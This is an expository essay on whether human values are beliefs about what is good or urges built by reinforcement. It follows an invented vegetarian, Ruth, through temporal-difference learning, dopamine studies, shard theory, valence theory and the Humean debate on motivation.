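# Are human values beliefs about what is good, or urges shaped by reinforcement?

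## What separates a value held as a belief from one felt as an urge?

Human values are the things people care about fairly consistently, such as honesty, a religion, the welfare of animals or the success of their children. People judge actions and whole lives by them. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about what state of mind a value is. On the reinforcement account, values are urges towards or away from things, built up by past reward and punishment. On the belief account, they are beliefs that something is good or that there is reason to do it, so a value can be true or false, much as a belief about the weather can. Many writers combine the two accounts.

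The two accounts differ most visibly when a value changes. "I used to want that" and "I was wrong to think that mattered" seem to describe different kinds of event. A person who loved loud concerts at twenty and prefers quiet at fifty has undergone a mere change, and seldom thinks the earlier preference was a mistake. When a person treats the change as correcting a mistake, as a slaveholder who became an abolitionist would, it is a revision.

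Desire is the general word for wanting, from hunger to a lifelong aim. An urge is a felt pull to do or avoid something now, whether or not the person approves of it. A belief represents things as being a certain way and is mistaken if they are not. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, points out that philosophers often define desire by its function, as what combines with belief to produce action, and that no particular feeling has to come with it. Pettit then asks whether desire must be responsive to evidence and truth as belief is, which is the main question in the dispute about values.

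Reinforcement is the strengthening of a behaviour by its good results. The psychologist Edward Thorndike watched cats learn to escape from a box by lifting a lever. In his "Law of Effect" of 1911, he concluded that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in a situation where that response brought satisfaction, and less likely to repeat one that brought discomfort. According to Mandelbaum and Millière's *Associationist Theories of Thought* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025), B. F. Skinner later tied the strength of the habit to how often and how strongly reinforcement had followed. Neuroscientists now speak of a reward signal in the brain, which indicates whether something has gone well or badly and changes how the person values it later.

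### One change of mind, told twice

Ruth grew up eating meat. When she was twenty-four, a friend argued that pigs suffer much as dogs do, that hardly anyone needs bacon, and that a pleasant breakfast does not justify so much suffering. Ruth had no answer, and she stopped eating meat that week. For a long time afterwards, the smell of bacon made her want it badly. Ten years later, the same smell made her feel sick.

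Ruth is invented, but her course is common. *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (Rozin, Markwith and Stoess, 1997) cites an earlier study in which 48% of vegetarians reported cravings for meat, and those with moral reasons reported them as often as those with health reasons. The cravings typically faded, and even people who had loved meat came to find its smell nauseating. Only 12% had given dislike or repulsion as a cause of becoming vegetarian. In the 1997 paper's own sample of 103 people who avoided meat, about 53% agreed that they now avoided it because it was disgusting, while 14% named disgust among their original reasons.

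On the reinforcement account, Ruth's desire for bacon grew over thousands of breakfasts that paired its smell and taste with satisfaction. Her friend's argument affected her through the approval she got for agreeing, an ugly mental picture of a slaughterhouse, and the guilt she felt at her next sandwich. Refusing meat then brought its own rewards, including pride, and a pull away from meat formed beside the pull towards it. She still craved bacon because little had yet happened to weaken that appetite. Over ten years, she kept meeting the smell together with guilt and the slaughterhouse picture, until the smell alone could make her feel sick. Psychologists call this counterconditioning, in which a liking weakens or reverses because the thing liked repeatedly occurs with something unpleasant. On this account, Ruth's desires changed between the ages of twenty-four and thirty-four, but she found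 out nothing about whether eating bacon is right.

On the belief account, Ruth started with the opinion, probably never put into words, that there was nothing wrong with eating pigs. Her friend gave her a reason to think this was false. She weighed the reason, changed her mind, and changed her diet because she now believed she had reason to. The craving was never one of her values on this account, because it came from appetite, which persists whatever a person concludes. A defender of the account can explain the nausea as her feelings adjusting to her judgment. Ruth has come to see bacon as part of an animal that suffered, and it no longer looks like food to her.

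The reinforcement account easily explains Ruth's craving. It has more difficulty with the week of the argument, when she gave up a dependable pleasure because of a conclusion. The belief account explains that decision easily, but accounting for the rest requires adding appetite and some link between judgment and disgust. Rozin and colleagues did not set out to find the mechanism, but their interviews and observations suggested that people give up meat by both routes, some after a shock such as watching a slaughter and others after reading a book about animal rights.

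There is little evidence that reinforcement caused Ruth's late nausea. In *The relationship between meat disgust and meat avoidance*, Becker, Kozmér and colleagues (2022) followed 40 meat eaters who planned to give up meat for January. Only 11 gave it up completely. Those who cut down more reported larger rises in disgust (a correlation of −0.44 between change in intake and change in disgust), but a separate test of automatic associations showed no such link. The study had no control group, and growing disgust could itself have made cutting down easier. Becker and colleagues also propose an explanation that fits neither the belief account nor the reinforcement account. Humans may have evolved a default disgust at all meat as a protection against disease, which enjoyable meals suppress and abstinence lets return. If so, Ruth's nausea could have developed without ten years of guilt or a change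 in how she sees pigs.

Some people end up where Ruth did without any argument. Becker and colleagues quote an interviewee who gave up on a bacon sandwich after a strip of undercooked rind came away in their mouth. That person and Ruth might eat the same food for the rest of their lives, so what someone eats cannot show whether they are acting on a belief or an urge.

### Three things called a belief about value

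Writers use the phrase "belief about value" for three different things, and Ruth can supply a sentence for each.

"Raising pigs for bacon is wrong" is a belief that something is good or bad. It is about pigs and what people do to them. If it is false, that is because of something about pigs or about right and wrong, not because of Ruth's psychology.

Ruth's belief "I care more about animals than about breakfast" is about what she values. She could be mistaken if she really cares about her friend's good opinion instead. The belief could also be true even if pigs felt nothing.

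A value estimate is a stored quantity that represents how much reward a situation or action is expected to bring. Put into words, one might be "Eating this bacon would bring so much reward," though people don't normally say such things. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, describes how models of reinforcement learning produce these estimates. The modeller gives the learner a reward function, which lists the things that count as aims in themselves, such as nourishment and safety, and gives each a weight. The learner then works out from experience how much total reward, across all these kinds, each action tends to bring. People loosely call the resulting estimate a "belief" because it can be inaccurate. The bacon, for example, may turn out better or worse than expected.

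An argument for one of these may have no bearing on the others. Sripada reviews brain-imaging studies in which activity in two regions, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, rises with the expected value of food, money, attractive faces and even moral outcomes. These studies are good evidence that brains carry something like a value estimate, though critics whom Sripada answers argue that some learning directly adjusts the tendency to act, without estimating value. But the studies aren't evidence that Ruth thinks bacon is good, because her brain's estimate of its value may be high, and accurate, even when she is surest that eating it is wrong.

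The belief about herself is easier to confuse with the belief about pigs. People hold opinions about their own values and correct them, as when someone says, "I thought I wanted a big career, and then I had one and it was dull." A reinforcement theorist can accept every such case. Ruth's blood pressure isn't a belief, yet she can be wrong about it for years and then learn what it is. In the same way, she could form true or false opinions about urges that reward had built in her. The fact that people find out what they care about therefore doesn't show that caring itself consists in taking something to be good, which is what a defender of the belief account has to show.

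### Where the quarrel is over a word

Whether Ruth values bacon during that first winter of cravings depends heavily on how "value" is defined. The philosopher R. B. Perry held that "that which is an object of interest is eo ipso invested with value", where interest covers liking, desire and seeking. On that definition, she values bacon a good deal. Shard theory, a recent reinforcement account, defines value almost as broadly, counting any learned influence on action.

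In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) quotes Perry to disagree with him. For Watson, to value something is to think it good, and people can desire things they do not think good to any degree. He describes a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who, losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any value in the act, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. In Watson's view, whether a desire expresses a value depends on its source and its role among the person's ends. The same wish to eat, for example, may come from hunger or from a judgment that food is good for one. Ruth's craving does not count as a value because it does not come from her judgment.

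In *Valence & Normativity*, Steven Byrnes prefers to find out people's values by asking them. Ruth would say "not harming animals", and that would be her value even if she ate bacon every Sunday. Such a value may have little influence on conduct. Byrnes looks for it in how people react to their lapses, for example whether they feel bad, make excuses or avoid the subject. "Value" can also mean a hidden structure in the mind that the person is trying to discover. In that sense, Ruth's cravings and her statements are both clues, and she may not know yet whether she values bacon.

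Academic fields define "value" differently. Brosch and Sander (2013), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, contrast the "economic value" that neuroscientists measure when somebody chooses between options with the "core values" of social psychology, which are part of how people see themselves. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) defines values as beliefs linked to feeling, which refer to desirable goals and apply beyond particular actions and situations. By that definition, bacon is too specific to be a value, regardless of how Ruth feels about it. Because Schwartz defines values as beliefs from the outset, his definition isn't evidence for the belief account and can't show whether Ruth's concern for pigs is a belief or an urge.

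Byrnes suspects that the debate over what values are is mostly about definitions. He seems to be right about the question of bacon in the first winter, since nothing is left to dispute once everyone says what they mean by "value". But defining the word can't settle whether the friend's argument moved Ruth because she took it as a reason, because of the approval and guilt that came with it, or both.

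The belief account of values also allows for desires that aren't beliefs. Watson distinguishes wanting something from believing it good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a problem for the stronger thesis that desiring something is the same as believing it good. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, but they seem to have no idea of goodness. A defender of the belief account can attribute the rats' desires and Ruth's cravings to reinforcement and still hold that her vegetarianism is a belief about what is good.

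### Five tests

If the accounts differ in more than wording, they should lead to different predictions about how values change. The table shows what we would expect of Ruth under a simple version of each.

| Question | If her value is a pull built by reward | If her value is a belief |
|---|---|---|
| Does it change on evidence alone, without new reward? | No; an argument works only through the rewards and punishments around it | Yes, once she accepts the argument |
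| Does withdrawing the evidence undo the change? | No; the pull has to be retrained | Yes, unless she has other reasons |
| Does the change spread to logically connected values? | It spreads to whatever looks, smells or feels similar | It spreads to whatever the argument covers |
| Does she regard the old value as an error? | No more than a lost taste for loud music | Yes |
| What is left after she rejects it? | Much of the old pull | Nothing of the value, though urges may remain |

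The expectation about evidence comes from the study of associations, the links by which one thought or feeling calls up another. On the traditional view that Mandelbaum and Millière set out, only two things can alter an association: counterconditioning, and extinction, in which one half of the pair keeps appearing without the other. On this view reasons have no effect, so offering somebody $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper would not break the link. But modern reinforcement theory also includes model-based learning, in which a person works out the value of an action from a mental model of what it will lead to. If Ruth, when she still ate meat, had heard that a packet of bacon was contaminated, she would have valued eating it less at once, without having to get sick first. So a change in response to evidence supports the belief account only when it changes what she cares about for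 its own sake, not just her view of how to get it. Real arguments also seldom come free of reward, and Ruth's came from a friend.

Mandelbaum and Millière give an example of an aversion that outlasts the reason for it. A man eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and vomits. He then learns that somebody had poisoned it, so the fish was not to blame, but the taste still sickens him. A belief that the fish was bad would have gone away when he learned this. Suppose Ruth learned that pigs feel no pain. If she still refused bacon but could give no reason, her refusal would look like the man's aversion. But she might have picked up several other reasons by then. Rozin and colleagues compared 36 people who began avoiding meat for moral reasons with 26 who began for health reasons. The moral group now agreed more strongly with the listed reasons for avoiding meat, including reasons that had nothing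 to do with morality or health.

The two groups also differed in how widely they rejected animal foods. Out of a possible 27 points for rejecting nine foods, from pork to milk, the moral group averaged 23.8 and the health group 19.9. This is roughly what we would expect from their reasons, since concern for animals covers more of the list than worry about one's health. But pork also resembles beef, so an aversion that spreads by resemblance could produce some of the same pattern. Cases where the argument and the resemblance would lead to different choices are a better test. The friend's argument rules out leather shoes, which smell nothing like breakfast, but allows soya bacon, which smells like breakfast and harms no pig. Ruth's value is following the argument if she gives up the shoes and happily eats the soya bacon, and following the smell if she keeps the shoes and gags on the soya bacon.

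The simplest question to ask her is whether she regards the old value as an error, but her answer is perhaps the least reliable evidence. Byrnes argues that what people profess, even sincerely, depends heavily on how they like to see themselves, and "I saw that I was wrong" is more flattering than "my friends changed". It also matters what kind of mistake she reports. If she says "I was wrong about pigs", she is reporting a mistake about what is good, but if she says "I never really liked meat, it was just what we ate at home", she is reporting a mistake about herself, which a reinforcement theorist can easily accept.

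Philosophers call a desire recalcitrant when it persists after the person sincerely judges its object not worth having. Ruth's craving is recalcitrant if she now sees nothing in bacon worth wanting. Giving up meat may even increase the appetite for a time. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people randomly assigned to a 28-day pledge against meat reported more cravings than people who made no pledge. A defender of the belief account will reply, with Watson, that the craving was never the value. That reply is fair, but it needs a test, because otherwise any desire that outlasted an argument could be reclassified as an urge. Watson offers one by contrasting a celibate who thinks sex has some value but abstinence has more with a man who believes his sexual inclinations are the devil's work. Both feel the desire, but only the celibate thinks he is giving something up. So one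 can ask Ruth, when the craving is strong, whether going without bacon is a loss. If she says that it is, but that the pigs are worth it, she still sees some good in eating bacon and has decided that the pigs matter more.

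## How could reward build a value?

A reinforcement theorist traces Ruth's craving to thousands of satisfying breakfasts. Computer scientists have worked out how such learning could happen one breakfast at a time. In their best-known method, temporal-difference learning, the learner keeps an estimate of each situation's value and corrects it whenever things go better or worse than expected.

### How a stored value grows and fades

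The learner corrects its estimate by this rule:

new V(s) = V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the present situation, V(s) is the current estimate of its value, r is the reward received, and s′ is the next situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward received plus what the learner can now expect, minus what it expected before. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error goes into the new estimate.

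Suppose a bite of bacon brings a reward of 1, nothing of value follows it, and α is 0.5. Ruth's estimate for the bite starts at 0, so the first bite produces an error of 1. Half of that is added to her estimate, making it 0.5. The second bite raises it to 0.75 and the third to 0.875. Then Ruth catches a cold and the bacon tastes of nothing. The next bite produces an error of −0.875, so the estimate falls to about 0.44, then to 0.22 and 0.11 after two more bites. Real learning is probably slower. With α at 0.1, the estimate would need 22 rewarding bites to rise from 0 to 0.9.

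In this simple form, the rule raises or lowers an estimate only in response to experience. Hearing an argument doesn't change Ruth's estimate for the bite. Abstaining doesn't change it either, because she never takes the disappointing bites that would lower it.

Value also passes backwards to whatever predicts a reward. Suppose the smell of bacon always comes just before the bite, and let γ = 1 for simplicity. The table shows the estimated values of the smell and the bite over five breakfasts. The cold starts on the fourth.

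| Breakfast | Reward from the bite | Value of the smell afterwards | Value of the bite afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

The smell gains no value at the first breakfast because the bite that follows has no value yet. At the second, the bite is worth 0.5, so the smell's value rises even though the smell itself provides no food. At the fourth, the smell becomes more attractive even though the bacon is worse than expected, because Ruth smells it before she finds out. With more steps in the chain, value could spread from the smell to the café and its street. Reinforcement theorists explain the appeal of money or a good reputation in the same way, as value passed back from the things they have led to.

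### What dopamine neurons respond to

Some of the best evidence that brains learn like this comes from monkeys. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) describes a 1992 experiment in which the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and colleagues gave monkeys apple juice for pressing the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first, midbrain neurons that release the chemical dopamine fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the same neurons fired when the light blinked instead.

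In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the prediction error in temporal-difference learning behaves the same way. Juice that the monkey fully expects produces no error, so there is nothing to learn from it. The light comes without warning and raises what the monkey can expect, so the error occurs at the light instead. When expected juice failed to come, the neurons' firing also matched the prediction error, dropping below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due.

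Other neuroscientists have since disputed what dopamine does. Kent Berridge argues that it makes a cue attractive in the moment and need not teach the animal anything. Jeong and colleagues (2022) measured dopamine release in mice and concluded that it fits a different kind of learning, in which an animal that gets a reward looks back for what caused it. Pober mentions both challenges but considers the prediction-error model safe. That seems too confident, since Jeong and colleagues set out to replace it. But mice that look back for causes are still learning from reward, so the reinforcement account could be right even if the prediction-error model is wrong. There is a larger gap between learning about juice and becoming a vegetarian, and the monkey experiments do little to explain it.

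### Stored values and worked-out values

The rule above is an example of model-free learning, which attaches value directly to actions or situations based on past outcomes. A model-free learner can remember that turning left was good without remembering why. Model-based learning uses a mental model of consequences, so it would have put Ruth off a contaminated packet of bacon at once. In the introduction to the valence series, Steven Byrnes gives the example of someone who expects that going to the toy store would let them buy a ball. The model improves when its predictions turn out to be wrong. If the ball hits the ground without bouncing, the person stops expecting that ball to bounce.

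Model-based learners can respond to news faster than model-free learners. Suppose turning left on the way to work takes Ruth to a café that has bacon nine days in ten. If she is a model-based learner, she multiplies the chance of bacon by the reward and values the turn at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. When she hears that the café has closed, the chance and the value both drop to 0 before she has taken a step. If she is a model-free learner with α at 0.5, she has to walk there four times before the value drops below 0.1. The model-based method is quicker to adjust, but it requires her to think through the consequences each time. People seem to use both methods, and psychologists separate them with experiments that make a reward less appealing after a habit has formed.

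Even for a model-based learner, the news about the café changed only the 0.9. Nothing in the calculation could have changed the reward of 1 for eating bacon.

Suppose Ruth never had the argument with her friend. Alone one evening, she remembers her childhood dog and asks herself why the thought of eating it horrifies her when the thought of eating a pig does not. She can find no difference that matters, so she gives up meat. She has tasted nothing new, nobody has praised her, and she has learned nothing about where to get bacon. To cover human values, the reinforcement account has to explain changes like this one.

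### From juice to friendship

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI researchers, proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how simple rewards produce complicated values. A shard is an influence on decisions that forms through reinforcement and becomes active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, summarises the theory.

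Pope and Turner's main example, as *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* retells it, is a baby who enjoys juice. Inborn circuits respond to the sugar, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to it. The baby first becomes more likely to grab a juice pouch it can see. Later it learns to move around in search of one, and then to picture where one might be. By then the juice shard affects planning. When something brings juice to mind, the shard adds weight to plans that should lead to juice, which Pope and Turner call "bidding" for them. The shard is inactive in contexts unrelated to juice. In CHAI's social example, a friend's smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and a friendship shard begins to form.

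David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), suggests that reinforcement could be crude. When a child earns a lollipop, the brain might simply strengthen whatever it was computing in the last thirty seconds and had not been computing just before. That would include much besides the action that earned the lollipop, so Udell expects the child to end up caring about many things that tended to go with reward, and not about reward as such. This helps explain how reward could build people's values without making everyone who has heard of heroin want it. Udell argues that people foresee what heroin would do to them and avoid it because their existing values would suffer. Similarly, someone who dislikes their own egotism may turn down a prestigious law career that would feed it.

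Udell describes reflection as a negotiation among shards. This is a metaphor, since a shard is only a circuit, though larger shards can contain a good deal of foresight. The negotiation produces a common policy that gives each shard what it needs in the contexts where it applies. Udell thinks this looks much like testing a moral principle against one's intuitions. On Ruth's solitary evening, the memory of her dog brings her concern for animals into a context, breakfast, where it had never been active. A policy of not eating animals that can suffer then suits that concern without any new reward.

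This explains how the question could arise for her, but it leaves the result open. The breakfast shard had been reinforced thousands of times, and the theory gives no way to tell which bid was stronger except by seeing what she did. Udell also says that the negotiated policy is undetermined in cases that no shard covers, where someone who believed the principle would expect it to give an answer. Udell admits having no good account of how older people learn from mistakes long after making them, without being punished when they learn, but tentatively suggests that shards influence what a person keeps thinking about, and so reinforce themselves or weaken their rivals.

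### Thoughts that pass value to other thoughts

*Valence & Normativity* sets out Byrnes's theory that the brain gives a single number, called valence, to whatever thought a person is having. If the thought "I'm going to get up" has positive valence, it stays and the person probably gets up. If its valence is negative, another thought replaces it, most likely one about staying in bed.

A thought can get its valence in two ways. Sometimes an innate drive sets it directly, as when a hungry person starts to eat. Byrnes supposes that people have perhaps hundreds of such drives, including those for food, freedom from pain, being liked, compassion and revenge. Otherwise, the brain guesses from the valence of similar past thoughts. It updates these guesses by something like temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value of a situation according to what follows it. Opening Twitter, for example,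 gains value because a "like" often follows. Byrnes adds that what follows can be another thought, so a thought can gain or lose value while the person is only thinking.

This is how the reinforcement account could explain Ruth's evening. Suppose the thought of bacon has a value of 0.8 and the thought of a suffering animal has a value of −1. If the first thought leads straight to the second, and her brain uses the simple rule with α at 0.5 and γ at 1, the value of bacon drops to −0.1. When the same sequence happens again, it drops to −0.55. Ruth was already horrified by suffering, which Byrnes would trace to innate social drives. An argument needs some existing feeling like this to start from. Byrnes imagines telling somebody that they must wear trousers with an even number of belt loops, because otherwise the number would be odd. The argument doesn't persuade the listener, who has nothing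 against odd numbers of belt loops.

The same mechanism can also weaken a value. Byrnes describes a person who keeps switching between "I'll go to the gym and keep my resolution" and "I'll go to the loud, cold gym". Each thought follows the other, so the resolution loses some of its appeal and the noise becomes a little easier to bear. By the same reasoning, if Ruth keeps going back and forth between bacon and the pig, her horror should fade along with her appetite. The pig's actual likeness to the dog matters only through which thoughts she has and in what order. Byrnes can reply that facts and logic constrain the part of the brain that produces thoughts, so a bad comparison may not last long enough to pass on any value. Even so, Byrnes doesn't expect moral reflection to lead everyone to the same values, or even to have a fixed endpoint. Once a person comes to like a certain way of thinking,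 that liking affects every later step of their reflection.

Valence theory also explains why people disown some of their urges. A smoker who wants to quit notices that the urge to smoke gets in the way, so the thought "I have an urge to smoke" acquires a negative valence. Psychologists call such an urge ego-dystonic, and one that fits how a person wants to be ego-syntonic. The smoker lights up when attending to the taste and holds back when picturing themselves from the outside. Similarly, a plan that looks honest becomes slightly more appealing to a person who likes being honest. Byrnes therefore explains approving and disowning urges as the effect of valence on thoughts about oneself, without needing a separate faculty of judgment.

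Byrnes originally proposed that the valence of a thought is roughly the weighted sum of the valences of its parts, but revised this in June 2026. The original version implied that somebody who hates traffic jams should dislike the thought of avoiding one, because that thought contains the idea of a traffic jam. The revised version applies the sum only to the learned guess, and innate drives can override that guess, which is how a person can enjoy the thought of an enemy's defeat. In the traffic example, the person may be picturing clear roads, or switching between the jam and relief at having escaped it. Byrnes isn't sure of the details. The revision matters here because moral conclusions are so often negative, like "I won't harm animals". Explaining them now depends largely on social drives that Byrnes has only sketched.

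### Whether a desire is a reward or a prediction of one

*In Praise of Desire* (2014), by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, explains desire in terms of the reward system. They argue that a desire is more than an impulse to act, since desires also shape feelings, attention and learning. An example from the philosopher Warren Quinn supports their argument. He imagines a man who turns on every radio he passes, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The man has a strong disposition to act, but it seems odd to say that he wants the radios on.

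The reward theory of desire holds that a person desires something for its own sake if their brain treats it as a reward, meaning that it sets off reinforcement learning. Pober reports the theory's example of Juan, a beginner who steps back correctly in a dance and sees his partner smile. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, then he wanted the smile, or more likely the approval it stood for. On this theory, the desire is a lasting arrangement in the brain, like the wiring between a switch and a bulb, so Juan can want approval even while he is asleep.

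They distinguish such intrinsic desires from the more specific wants that come from combining an intrinsic desire with a belief. Reflection can easily change the specific wants. They could say that Ruth had always wanted creatures like her dog not to suffer, and that she came to believe that evening that pigs are such creatures. Her change of mind would then have corrected a real mistake, but one about pigs rather than about what is worth wanting. Schroeder also uses the neuroscience to argue that desires are not beliefs about the good.

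Pober thinks Arpaly and Schroeder have picked the wrong part of the reward system. In one example, Marge is disgusted by the idea of frog legs, but eats one to be polite and loves it. In another, Homer's mouth waters at a chocolate bar he adored as a child, but it turns out far too sweet. Since the frog legs reward Marge and the chocolate doesn't reward Homer, Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she had wanted frog legs all along and he had not wanted the chocolate. They can say that Marge wanted some taste that she didn't know frog legs had. Pober finds this strained and proposes that to desire something is for the reward system to predict that it will be rewarding. The main argument for this is that a desire has to move a person before they get what they want, and the reward comes too late to do that.

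Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this option and rejected it because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober sees no reason why a desire can't represent something. If Pober is right, the reinforcement account can allow for mistaken desires, which it had seemed to rule out. Homer's desire was mistaken, as he found out after one bite. But his prediction was about how rewarding the chocolate would be for him, and Ruth's conclusion was not a prediction about how much she would enjoy going without bacon.

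Sripada's valuationism uses language even closer to that of the belief account. In *Human Agent Architecture Has a Valuationist Structure*, Sripada claims that people always act on the basis of value representations, which represent goodness or badness. Each is a single, non-conceptual quantity, so a person could have one without any idea of goodness. It can therefore be inaccurate even if Ruth could not state it, defend it or derive it from a premise. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026) describes Sripada's 2025 version of the theory as one in which people consult these values at each decision and standing intentions explain little.

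A valuationist can explain Ruth's evening by saying that reflection gave her brain different options and consequences to evaluate. *Beyond Deliberation* adds that her values may have been shifting before she began to think. It describes a woman who chose a career she judged right for her. Months later, the plan no longer moves her, though she has learned nothing new and hasn't reconsidered it. While she rested, her brain may have replayed old experiences and updated the value attached to the plan. Her memories may also have lost detail and taken on a different emotional tone. On this proposal, she starts to deliberate only when such changes, or a conflict between them, grow large enough to make thinking worth the effort. Replay also qualifies the earlier claim that model-free values need new experience to change, because replaying old experience may be enough.

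If that is right, some people who believe they reasoned their way to a new value were partly recognizing a change that had already happened. But the same work also finds valuationism incomplete, because values at the moment of choice don't fully explain what people choose. Someone committed to a career usually doesn't consider incompatible jobs at all, even jobs they would value highly. The intention seems to exclude those options before the person evaluates them.

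### What the accounts take for granted

Temporal-difference learning takes the reward r as given. Critics of shard theory object that genes supply much more than a few crude rewards. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues pooled fifty years of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and found that genetic differences accounted for an average of 49% of the variation between people. Estimates for political attitudes are around 40%, and twin studies find some genetic influence even on vegetarianism.

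These figures describe differences between people but don't explain how those differences arise. A gene that made approval slightly more rewarding would change r in thousands of encounters, so two children who learned by the same rule could grow up with different values. Byrnes expects this, since the strength of drives such as compassion seems to vary from person to person. Pope also accepts that genes may explain about half the variation in values, and says that shard theory is about how they do it. This reply is sound, but it makes the theory compatible with almost any estimate of heritability. It is harder for the theory to explain why growing up in the same home does little to make siblings more alike on most traits. If parents' praise and punishment did much to build values, a shared home should have a larger effect.

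In 2019, the neuroscientists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield pointed out that an engineer can give a machine points for winning a game, but nobody awards points in ordinary life. The brain therefore has to determine for itself what counts as a reward. They suggested that it compares a person's present state with a desired one, on many dimensions at once, and treats progress towards the desired state as rewarding. On this account, water is very rewarding to a thirsty person but barely rewarding after three glasses.

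This works well for thirst, because evolution can set the goal. It's less clear what sets the goal of never harming an animal. If Ruth adopts that goal by reasoning, refusing bacon is rewarding because she already values animals, so the reward can't be what made her value them. A reinforcement theorist can answer that she acquired the goal earlier as a means to something else, such as approval, which she acquired as a means to an earlier goal, and so on back to the inborn ones. Nobody has traced such a history for a real moral conviction. Rigoli offers a computational theory of people's ultimate values but leaves open how much inbuilt feeling, learning and society each contribute to them.

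The rule also takes as given the situations, s, to which values attach. Suppose that Ruth, at fifty, has been persuaded that eating meat is fine after all, and eats it without guilt. When she reads a menu, she still sorts the dishes into those with meat and those without, and rarely thinks to sort them by price or by how filling they are. Her old value still shapes how she sorts the dishes, which affects what she orders even if she now rates meat and vegetables equally. Some of what a person values may therefore lie in how they divide up their options, which a list of value estimates would leave out.

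A defender can reply that the categories merely reflect the values, since an engineer who knows the rewards can calculate which distinctions are worth drawing. That is true of a well-designed machine, but people get their categories from many sources. In 2018 Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim had French and German speakers watch films and press a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press when someone changed direction, which French tends to mark with a new verb. A difference in what the two groups find rewarding is unlikely to explain this. A reinforcement theorist could accept all this and count habits of sorting among the things that experience builds. They would then have to accept that Ruth can sincerely change her opinion of meat, and even lose her aversion to it, but keep asking the old question about every meal.

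## Can a belief about what is good move a person to act?

During her evening alone, Ruth concluded that she had a reason not to eat pigs. The next morning at the supermarket, she passed the bacon and bought mushrooms. Her conclusion may have moved her by itself. Or an older wish to protect animals like her dog may have moved her, and the conclusion only helped her see which purchases would harm them.

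Followers of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would explain the mushrooms by the older wish. As Law describes it in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, the Humean theory of motivation holds that no belief, whatever its content, moves anyone to act without the help of a separate desire. Humeans accept that Ruth's reasoning changed what she bought, but they think it could do so only because she already wanted something, just as a map helps only a traveller who wants to go somewhere. If the Humeans are right, a value can't simply be a belief, because values move people.

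### The shopper and the detective

Modern defences of the theory often start from a story that Elizabeth Anscombe told in 1957, which Sobel and Copp (2001) retell in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he bought. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record because it ought to fit the world, whereas a desire is like the list because the world ought to fit it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

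Michael Smith argued in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) that nobody acts for a reason without a desire, and he refined the argument in a 1994 book. It relies on a difference between how beliefs and desires respond when a person sees that the world doesn't match them. If Ruth believes there is oat milk in the fridge and then sees that there is none, her belief tends to disappear. If she wants there to be oat milk, her desire tends to survive and lead her to go to the shop. Smith argues that anyone who acts for a reason has a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit, which is to have a desire.

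Sobel and Copp find a problem in Smith's use of the word "sees". If seeing that the fridge is empty includes believing that it is empty, Smith's explanation of belief is circular. If it means only that the fridge looks empty, the explanation fails in other cases, such as when an experienced driver on a hot road sees what look like puddles but still believes the road is dry. Some desires also behave as Smith expects beliefs to. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, only while they are doing well. She really wants them to win, but the desire fades once she sees them losing.

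A Humean might say instead that beliefs, unlike desires, *ought* to change to fit the facts. Sobel and Copp reply that some more basic difference between the two must explain why this rule applies only to beliefs. They think beliefs and desires differ in many ways, including their roles in inference.

This criticism damages Smith's definitions more than it damages the Humean theory, since a Humean could accept a more complicated definition of desire and still deny that belief moves anyone. Smith's argument has a more serious gap. Alex Gregory points out in *Are All Normative Judgments Desire-Like?* (2017) that it shows at most that a motivating state must have the direction of fit of a desire. The same state might also have that of a belief. Smith argues separately that no state can have both, but Gregory finds that argument dubious. Philip Pettit had already complained in *Humeans, anti-humeans,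 and motivation* (1987) that Smith's arguments would not settle the issue for the Humeans. Looking back in 2024, Smith was still convinced that Hume was right about motivation.

Gregory thinks the best argument for the Humean theory is its simplicity. The theory would explain everything people do with just two kinds of mental state, desires and beliefs about how to satisfy them.

### A man who turns on radios

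Quinn's man who turns on every radio he passes seems to have a goal in Smith's sense, because when he sees that a radio is off, he tends to make it play. But he doesn't want to hear music or the news, or to break a silence, and Quinn concluded that the disposition gives him no reason to turn the knob. It doesn't help anyone else make sense of him either. If Ruth's hand drew back from bacon in the same way, her friends could predict what she would buy but not understand what she saw in avoiding it.

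According to Quinn, the man is missing the thought that turning on radios is good in some way. If he is right, ordinary wanting involves an opinion about what is good, which supports the belief account. But the man also takes no pleasure in radios and feels no attraction to them. On the reward theory of desire, he lacks the desire because his brain doesn't treat a playing radio as a reward. A Humean can say that wanting requires any of these in addition to a bare disposition to act. The example therefore leaves open whether the missing element is a belief.

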